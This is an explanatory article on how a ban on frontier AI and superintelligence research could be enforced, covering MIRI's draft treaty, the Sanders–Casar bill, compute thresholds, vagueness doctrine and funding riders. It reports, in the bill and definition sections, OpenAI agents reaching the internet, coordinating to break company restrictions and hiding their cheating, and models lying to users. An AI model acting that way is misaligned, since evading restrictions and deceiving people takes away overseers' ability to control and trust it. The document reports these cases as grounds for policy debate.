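# Enforcing a Ban on AI Research Through Funding Restrictions and Criminal Prosecution

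## What a ban on AI research would have to stop, and who proposes one

An AI research ban is a law or treaty that forbids specified research or development in artificial intelligence, permanently or until certain conditions are met. Most proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and above all artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that would exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. Supporters fear that nobody could control such a system. Opponents expect a ban to do more harm than good, or to fail because other countries would continue the work. A state would probably enforce a ban by cutting off funding for the research and prosecuting the people and companies that continue it.

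In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two texts, neither of them in force, put that demand into legal form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a model treaty written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the US Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas.

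### What frontier research needs

Developers build a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of text, images and code. The total is the model's training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is the easiest input for a government to detect. As Scher and colleagues point out, frontier work takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which investigators can look for through supply-chain records and power consumption. The supply of these chips also depends on a few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

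A company that spends billions of dollars on data centres leaves a financial trail, because its banks, investors and suppliers all keep records. Smaller purchases are much harder to trace. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Such a purchase would hardly stand out in a university's accounts. The cluster would also be too small to train a frontier model. Running at half of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need roughly four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and the largest models already take more than ten times as many operations.

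Authorities can also trace skilled people through payroll records, visas and published papers. But a researcher who loses a job keeps the knowledge, and one who breaks the law has good reason to stop publishing. Restricting data would be a poor way to enforce a ban, because much of it comes from the open internet, it is easy to copy, and the same dataset can be used for a lawful product.

A ban would also have to cover algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. An improved method may fit in a short file or in one person's memory. Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, which is known as algorithmic progress, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective each year. MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which is why its draft controls hardware first and adds limits on research. Funding restrictions should work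 best against large training projects, whose spending is easy to see, and worst against a small group with a good idea and a modest budget. A state would have to rely mainly on prosecution to stop such a group, with little physical evidence to start from.

### Refusing money, requiring a licence, pausing, banning

People use the word "ban" for very different legal measures. If a government refuses to fund a line of research, the research stays legal and anyone with private money can continue it. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so such a refusal would mainly affect universities and public laboratories. A licence requirement also leaves the work legal, as long as the developer gets permission first. Proceeding without permission is an offence that is fairly simple to prove, and the regulator learns from the applications who is doing what. A temporary pause forbids the work for everyone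 until a particular date or event. A criminal ban makes the work itself an offence for which individuals can go to prison, and the regulator gets no applications from people who intend to break it.

Both of the main texts mix these measures. The MIRI draft agreement leaves small training runs unrestricted, requires approval for larger ones and forbids the largest. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development, require federal approval afterwards and permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders had earlier introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), in March 2026. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. That bill targets buildings, which are hard to hide, and would not itself make any research illegal.

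A criminal ban requires more of the state than any of the other measures. Legislators must first define the forbidden conduct precisely enough for researchers to tell whether a project is lawful and for banks to tell whether a payment is. The state must then stop public and private money from reaching the work. Some of the work will continue anyway, so investigators must detect it, and prosecutors must prove both that it happened and that the accused had the mens rea, or state of mind, that the offence requires (knowledge or intent, for example). Courts must impose penalties heavy enough to deter people who may expect very large rewards. Other countries must also do all of this, or the work will move to those that don't.

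A failure at an early step undermines the later ones. If the definition is vague, banks will either block lawful research or let forbidden research through, and defendants will argue that they could not have known. If detection is poor, a twenty-year sentence may deter very few people. The last step, which concerns other countries, worries even those who favour a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that under a US–China deal without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they come from advocates of a halt, who have no motive to understate what a national ban could achieve.

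### The MIRI draft agreement

They propose a treaty that would start with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Those two would form an Executive Council, which would decide by unanimous consent, and other states would join over time. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, inspect facilities and keep the technical definitions current. The first of the draft's fifteen articles, modelled on the opening of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bars each member from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in its jurisdiction work towards it.

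The limits on training depend on compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Members would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. So that compliance could be checked, members would have to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. The ceiling is low by current standards. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Scher and colleagues defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that a threshold set too high could be disastrous.

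The draft also restricts research on training methods that would bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence or sharply cut the compute they need. It does the same for research that would undermine monitoring, such as techniques for spreading a training run over scattered computers. Some of this research would be controlled, meaning it could continue under the Technical Body's supervision, and some would be banned, meaning no member could conduct, assist or permit it. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each member would create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. The draft uses financial pressure chiefly against violators, who could face trade and asset restrictions as well as visa bans. As a last resort, it allows narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence.

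Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think it would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, but say advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will does not exist. MIRI therefore sketches a gradual route, in which the two governments first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss could speed this up, which is possible but makes the plan depend on an event that nobody can schedule.

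### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the American bill on 3 September 2026, the same day OpenAI released Astra, a new model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, pointed to an episode in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

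Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would generally pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before development and obtain its approval before public deployment, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

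The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Individuals who break or circumvent the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The release contains no separate rule for investors. After a violation, companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

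So far, Congress has only referred the bill to committees, the Senate version to Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to Oversight. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) found that the Senate version had not moved as of 2 December. Sanders's declaration, made in a speech that day, had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

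He will do so in better conditions, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Sanders expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings, though in this Congress his bill went to a different committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, among supporters of similar proposals. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but that figure does not show how many would support imprisoning researchers. Other Democrats with national ambitions, such as Governors Gavin Newsom and Wes Moore,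 have so far proposed oversight. A president who opposes the bill can also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hearings seem likely in 2027, but the bill seems unlikely to become law before the presidency changes hands in January 2029.

### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors cite the companies' own statements. Sanders says that if the people who build these systems admit they are losing control of them, it is irresponsible to let them build stronger ones. His office also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Some of the industry's staff agree with him. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI,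 and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself and not for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements don't show how many of their colleagues share the concern.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejected the bill on the day it was announced. In his statement for ITIF (2026), he argues that AI already brings tangible benefits in medicine, science and productivity, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. He adds that China will not stop just because the United States does, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying dangers in place.

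Castro and the MIRI team largely agree that a halt in one country would not work. Castro concludes that America should keep its lead, while the MIRI team concludes that the agreement must include China from the start. The bill fits neither position well, because its domestic pause would begin without waiting for a treaty. Casar acknowledges that some in the tech industry object to this. Better enforcement would not resolve the deeper disagreement about risk. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping, but someone who thinks the figure is far smaller, or meaningless, will see a ban mainly as a loss of new medicines.

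Others want limits on AI but not this ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has announced that the company will delay training its next frontier model while it strengthens safety measures. A company can reverse such a decision at any time, and Casar objects to voluntary commitments on the grounds that no other industry gets to regulate itself by its own appetite for risk.

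President Donald Trump opposes all binding limits. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that the United States is winning. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. He has accepted voluntary measures. An order in June invited developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov noted in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Trump could veto a ban, and a treaty led by Washington and Beijing would need a president willing to negotiate it. Even if Congress overrode his veto, the Justice Department, whose head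 he appoints, would decide whom to charge.

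## Defining the prohibited research

Before the Justice Department can charge anyone under a ban, Congress has to define the crime. It could forbid work that produces a system with certain capabilities, training runs above a certain size, research in listed fields, or any work done with the aim of building superintelligence. These definitions would cover different people and differ in how well a researcher can tell, before starting, whether a project is legal.

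### What the finished system can do

The Sanders–Casar bill defines what it bans mainly by capability, and its sponsors changed their wording within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued on 3 September, defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. A system would also qualify if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, such as by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Early press coverage mixed two standards. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* described a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", then gave the summary's lower standard of matching it.

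By 23 September the definition was narrower. The sponsors' release (reprinted in the Orlando Advocate) defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It also drops the word "undermining", which might have covered a system merely very good at propaganda. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different version, taken from the bill's text, in which the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

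The earlier wording sets a lower bar, because matching people is easier than exceeding them and "a broad range" could mean a few dozen tasks out of thousands, while "most" means more than half. One argument for the lower bar is that a ban that applies only once a system outperforms people in most fields might apply too late. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, because such a system could automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Under the later wording, the bill has to deal with human-level systems through its pause and its licensing rules.

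Neither the release nor Stan's account repeats the clause about easy modification. If the bill keeps the clause, it will matter most to people who publish their models for anyone to download. How easily a model can be improved depends on what other people discover later, so a model could be legal when published and illegal a year later because someone else found an easy way to improve it.

Both wordings also leave open which humans the system has to beat. The law would be very different depending on whether the comparison is with an average adult, a trained specialist or the best person in the world. Someone also has to divide human thought into domains and count them, and the result would depend heavily on how they did it.

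### Whether existing models already qualify

Under the summary of 3 September, a prosecutor could make a reasonable case against a model that is already on sale. In 2025 Scher and colleagues pointed to models that solve hard exam questions and technology companies that claim AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. If such models are compared with an ordinary adult on translation, programming and exam questions, they arguably match human performance and so meet the summary's definition. The defence would answer that a few desk tasks do not amount to "a broad range".

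The wording of 23 September makes the case harder. The outcome would depend on whether the list of domains consists of written tests, which favour the models, or gives more weight to months-long projects or dealing with other people, which favour humans. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which is probably right as far as the definition of superintelligence goes.

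The bill has another capability test. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Deception is already common. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the July incident, according to Axios, and Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive people would cover models that millions of people use every day. However, Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, and Tom's Guide writes only that the bill would "restrict" systems with dangerous capabilities. These accounts leave it unclear whether the characteristics are only grounds for an investigation,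 in which case existing products are safe for now, or part of the offence, in which case several companies would be breaking the law on its first day.

Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A company could try to avoid that description by having an employee approve each step. Legislators would need to decide how much involvement counts as human input, and Casar probably wouldn't accept a signature at the end of an automated process.

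### How much compute it used

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments because it is a number. Engineers estimate a language model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) times the number of text fragments it trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can do this calculation before buying computer time, and a prosecutor can repeat it afterwards from the company's records.

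That hypothetical model would fall between the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ and the bill's line of 10²⁵, as do some well-known systems. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A company could therefore repeat either project under the American bill's pause, but doing so would violate the treaty. The MIRI draft lets governments revise the thresholds during negotiations or once the agreement is in force.

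The weakness of a limit on training operations is that the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. A wasteful developer could commit a crime by training a model worse than one a careful developer trained legally, and this mismatch will grow as methods improve. The law would also need rules for counting operations. A developer might train a model in stages and claim that each stage was a separate run, or use a large existing model to write the training material for a small one. Operations in 8-bit arithmetic also take less computing power than those in 16-bit arithmetic, but a simple count would include both at the same weight. Tax and pollution laws contain many rules of this kind, so drafting them should be tedious but possible.

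A compute threshold for training does not restrict research into training methods. Someone who discovers how to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual compute could write the discovery down without crossing the threshold.

### Listed fields of research

MIRI therefore adds a list of restricted fields. The wording in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* comes from the website of the 2025 book in which two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue for a halt. It restricts research that meets any of these conditions:

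- It improves the methods used to create frontier models, in a way that would raise their capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient.
- It concerns training spread over many separate computers, or training designed for consumer or other widely available hardware.
- It explores approaches to AI other than machine learning, the family of methods in which a program learns from data.
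- It advances the manufacture of AI chips or their components.
- It produces designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The condition on approaches other than machine learning is very broad. It contains no test of danger, so on its face it covers hand-written rules for scheduling trains and the search methods in old chess programs. Scher and colleagues' own account of the agreement is narrower. Restrictions would start with certain machine learning research and extend to other approaches only if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The reason for the broader version is that a list naming only today's techniques could miss the next one. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AlphaGo, the program that led the field in 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages through which developers now build models.

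Article VIII requires the Research Controls division of the treaty's agency, in which every member country has a representative, to classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled. Member countries may not support banned research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The division can also change the boundary between banned and controlled research, or redefine the restricted fields, when conditions change or when a researcher, an organisation or a member country asks it to.

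The article itself contains no exemptions. Scher and colleagues promise explicit exemptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars, and would let developers carry out approved medium-sized training runs with methods from an official list. The draft frees small training runs only from its limits on size, so a small run that tests a forbidden idea is still restricted research.

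Letting an agency revise the list keeps the ban up to date but raises the question of who writes the criminal law. American courts would probably not treat the division's decisions as binding by themselves. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not enforceable law in American courts. Congress could instead have a US agency adopt each change. It already allows the Attorney General to add new drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Each change could apply only to future conduct, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal when they did them.

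### The researcher's aim

Congress could also forbid research that aims to create programs more capable in general than human beings. Criminal law often depends on unobservable purposes. For example, whether a killing is murder depends partly on what the killer intended and believed. An offence based on aims also wouldn't require anyone to predict the results of research, since researchers know what they are trying to build even if they don't know whether it will work. The leading companies would be the easiest to catch because many of them openly state the goal of surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks, as Scher and colleagues note.

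If the law defined prohibited research by its stated aim, companies would presumably stop stating that aim. A company could delete it from its website and keep running the same code, or present its work as a general scientific assistant that only answers questions. Such an assistant might be just as powerful as the system the law was meant to prevent. Legislators could respond by covering any program meant to learn, perform tasks or answer questions "in full generality", but they would then have to define generality, which raises the same difficulties as the capability draft.

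Advocates of a halt fear superintelligence regardless of what its developers intended, so a ban based on researchers' aims can also fail to prevent what they fear. A team that built a superintelligence while trying only to improve a coding product would commit no offence. The ban would also criminalise a hobbyist who tried to build one on a laptop.

Its defenders reply that a law can slow a field down even if people can evade it. Most researchers want to publish their work and want the people around them to approve of it, so they would avoid a subject that society had declared criminal. This seems plausible for academics, but less so for companies that already keep their methods secret. Prosecutors would have to prove those companies' aim from messages and conduct, as they prove mens rea in other cases.

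### Vague laws and unpredictable results

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits how loosely Congress can write any of these offences. Courts hold a criminal law void for vagueness if it is so unclear that ordinary people have to guess at its meaning, or so open-ended that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves whom it covers. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma statute that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in their locality. Wages varied from one employer to another, and the boundaries of a locality were unclear. The terms "human cognitive performance" and "most domains" are unclear in much the same way.

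The government could answer with *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not when that fact is merely hard to prove. Congress or the new department could therefore fix a capability test by publishing a set list of tasks and the scores of a specified group of people. Without such a list, the definition is vague in the sense the Court described. Even then, a company whose system beat human experts at nearly everything would struggle to challenge the definition, because courts generally reject vagueness claims from defendants whose own conduct plainly fits the words of the law.

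Even with a published test, a developer would have to start training a system before its capabilities appeared. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge. A developer may therefore start a training run in good faith and find out months later that it has produced an illegal system.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests how courts might react. The case concerned a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that carried a serious risk of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, which the Supreme Court found too uncertain. The Court had no general objection to laws under which juries or judges assess how risky a defendant's actual conduct was. By analogy, a court could examine a finished AI system and hear evidence about its performance. If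 prosecutors brought charges before training ended, the jury would have to imagine the system that the run was going to produce. But if they wait until the system exists, the ban has already failed. Scher and colleagues stress that governments must stop dangerous systems before training, because afterwards they would also have to control every use of the model.

The bill's sponsors have partly addressed this problem. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could face prison if they violate the law "recklessly", which should protect a developer who had no reason to expect the result. According to the same account, the new department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. This power suits capability tests better than prosecution does, because a company that has received a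 written order about a named system cannot claim that it had to guess what the law required.

### Advance rulings and licences

A ban can also address the vagueness objection by letting researchers ask beforehand what it covers. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rules for shops that sold drug paraphernalia, giving some weight to the fact that a business may be able to clarify a regulation by asking the authorities. Article VIII requires the Research Controls division to answer researchers' questions about what is restricted and what is banned. Researchers who keep to MIRI's list of approved training methods would not need to ask. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so a regulator could write to them directly whenever the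 rules changed.

Stan reports that under the American bill, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department and would have to submit its plans before development. The company could then find out whether its project was allowed. But the pause and the ban on superintelligence would both begin before the department was ready to answer such questions. The delay hardly matters for the pause, because 10²⁵ is a clear number, but it matters a good deal for the definition of superintelligence, which is less clear.

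The Justice Department already runs a scheme of this kind for foreign bribery. A company can describe a planned transaction and ask whether it would be legal. The department replies within 30 days of receiving full information, and a favourable reply creates a presumption of legality that prosecutors must overcome. The department has issued only a few dozen of these opinions in more than four decades, which suggests companies dislike describing doubtful plans to the people who might prosecute them. AI researchers would also worry about handing an unpublished idea to a government office.

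A ruling also has to bind prosecutors. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they were entitled to refuse. An American researcher who relied on a US agency's ruling would have a similar defence. Relying on an international body's ruling might not be enough unless Congress made that body's rulings binding.

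A regulator cannot predict the result of a training run any better than the developer can, but it can approve a particular method at a particular scale and accept the risk of a surprising result. A law that made it a crime to start a run without approval, or to exceed the terms of that approval, would be much easier to defend in court than a ban on any system that "exceeds human cognitive performance". But the state would have to examine a great deal of harmless work, and would share the blame if it approved something dangerous.

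### Eight chips in a university laboratory

Suppose a university group owns eight H100 chips and has an idea for training language models with less compute. It trains one small model in the usual way and another with the new method, for a week each. At half the chips' peak 16-bit speed, each training run performs about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.

The group's work falls outside both versions of the capability definition, because models this small perform far below human level across most domains, or even a broad range of them. The definition covers only systems, so it doesn't cover the group's method, even though a large company might later use that method to build something far stronger.

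The compute thresholds allow the experiment too. Each run uses about a quarter of the 10²² operations at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval, and roughly one four-thousandth of the bill's threshold. A single run could last 29 days before the group needed approval, and the group uses half as many chips as the draft allows outside monitored facilities. If regulators added a project's experiments together, however, the fifth week-long run would take the group over the approval threshold. The experiment could also fall under the American bill's pause, which covers modifying and fine-tuning large systems. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in 2024, took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Fine-tuning it with the new method would violate the pause, however little compute the test used.

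Article VIII would restrict the project from the start, because the method makes AI development more efficient. The group could argue that a technique tested on small models is not one of the "methods used to create frontier models". But a journal's reviewers will first ask whether it works at larger scale, and the group will be eager to say yes. If the method also allows training on ordinary gaming hardware, it meets a second condition on the list. The Research Controls division would then decide whether the work could continue under monitoring or had to stop.

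Under an aim-based law, the same experiment could be legal or criminal depending on its purpose. A group could legally run code to reduce a medical language model's electricity bill, but another group would commit an offence by running identical code as a step towards superintelligence.

Only the list of fields reliably covers this kind of work, and a government cannot ignore such work if it wants its limits on chips to last. Under Article VIII, the group would be safest describing its idea to the division before switching on the chips, but the article sets no deadline for a reply.

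## Withdrawing public research money

A university group with eight chips probably uses government grants to pay its students, and may have used them to buy the chips. The government could stop such a project by refusing to fund it, without having to prove a crime. The best evidence of how well this works comes from biology, where the United States has withheld money from embryo research, stem-cell research and experiments on dangerous viruses.

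### Riders, conditions and penalties

Congress usually withholds money through a rider, a clause in an annual spending bill that forbids an agency to use its funds for a stated purpose. Congress must renew the rider every year, but the bill that contains it has to pass anyway. Officials who knowingly spend money in violation of a rider can in theory go to prison under the Antideficiency Act. Such prosecutions are practically unheard of, but agencies are careful to comply.

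Agencies can avoid more research than a funding restriction prohibits. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". That wording allows research on gun injuries. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, an earlier version of the bill would have cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had reportedly spent on gun research the year before, and Congress then earmarked the same sum for other work. In response, the CDC largely avoided the subject for two decades. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, later came under the same rider but did not consider it so limiting.

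A rider can also stop private research if the law requires a permit for it. Spending bills since fiscal 2016 have contained such a rider on gene editing, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). It bars the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review trials in which researchers create or modify an embryo with heritable genetic changes, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. Nobody can legally run such a trial without the agency's review, so the rider blocks privately funded trials too. If Congress set up a licensing department for AI, it could later use a rider to stop the department from processing applications for the largest training runs.

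Agencies add their own conditions to each grant. NIH (2026) describes its biosafety rules as "a term and condition of award", and a university that takes NIH money must follow them even in experiments that NIH does not fund. A similar condition on AI grants could cover research that a company sponsors at a university.

If a recipient breaks the conditions, the agency can end the grant and demand repayment of money spent on forbidden work. A university that falsely certified its compliance may also face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle such a case over falsified research data, and the former employee who reported it received a share.

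The government can also debar an organisation, which excludes it from federal grants and contracts generally. In January 2025 the health department debarred EcoHealth Alliance for five years. The New York non-profit had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the department had already debarred for ten years. The penalty was severe for EcoHealth, which relied heavily on federal grants, but the Wuhan institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and could carry on with Chinese money.

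### Why refusing to pay is legally easier

Nobody has a constitutional right to a research grant, and Congress can decline to pay for something even if it may not forbid it. The Congressional Research Service recounts that opponents of the Hyde Amendment, a rider that bars federal payment for most abortions, challenged it as soon as Congress passed it. The Supreme Court upheld the rider in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), although it held at the time that the Constitution protected abortion.

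Vague wording is also less of a problem in grant conditions. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted criteria for arts grants that might have been too vague for a criminal law, because a rejected applicant loses only a subsidy. A phrase such as "exceeds human performance across most domains" could defeat a prosecution, but courts would probably uphold it in a grant condition. The agency can also debar someone without a jury, on the balance of the evidence.

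Courts still place some limits on grant cancellations. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and federal judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Officials can also change research in ways that are harder to challenge. UA.News' *US scientist removes cash payments from HIV study* reports that an independent group, Grant Witness, found changes to 8.6% of renewed NIH grants in 2025, compared with 0.4% in 2023. Fourteen plaintiffs allege that reviewing and cancelling grants in this way is censorship, while NIH says it was trying to fund the most significant science. A funding ban on some AI research would give officials similar power over machine-learning grants, including those for harmless work.

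### Embryo research after 1996

The Dickey–Wicker Amendment has been in federal spending law since 1996. It bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for studies that destroy embryos or expose them to more risk than the law allows for fetuses in the womb. *Human Embryo Research* (Stith-Coleman, 1998) describes the fiscal 1998 version, which covered all federally supported work of this kind.

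The rider stopped little research already under way, because NIH had funded almost none. It mainly kept NIH from starting a programme that an expert panel had recommended in 1994. Private research remained legal. When James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, he used money from the Geron Corporation and a laboratory separate from his federally funded work. Fertility clinics also continued to create embryos for paying patients.

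In one early case, NIH cut ties with Mark Hughes, a geneticist who tested embryos for inherited disease, after concluding that he had used federal resources for the work. He moved to another university and continued the tests with private money, which the rider did not prohibit.

The rider also caused years of argument about embryonic stem cells, because researchers destroy an embryo to obtain them but can then grow the cells indefinitely. The health department decided in 1999 that it could fund work on the cells as long as someone else paid for destroying the embryos. President Barack Obama relaxed other limits by executive order in 2009, but Congress renewed the rider the same week, and Epstein Becker Green's *Congressional Activity on hESC Research* warned that the legal position was still unclear. A judge briefly halted the funding in 2010, but an appeals court later accepted the department's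 interpretation.

### Stem cells and California's $3 billion

The limits that Obama relaxed dated from 9 August 2001, when President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells grown from one embryo. NIH first counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Laboratories that wanted to use newer lines had to buy separate equipment and keep separate accounts so that no federal money paid for that work.

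*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared publications in this field with those in similar fields and estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners then drove a recovery. At Harvard, for example, Douglas Melton's group used private money to create 17 new stem cell lines and gave them to other scientists.

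California's response was much larger. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research over about ten years and wrote a right to conduct such research into the state constitution. It also created a state agency to award the grants, with priority for work the federal government was unlikely to fund. Lawsuits delayed the main bond sales until 2007. The planned average of $300 million a year far exceeded NIH's spending on human embryonic stem cells, about $40 million in fiscal 2005, though the state money also covered other kinds of stem cells.

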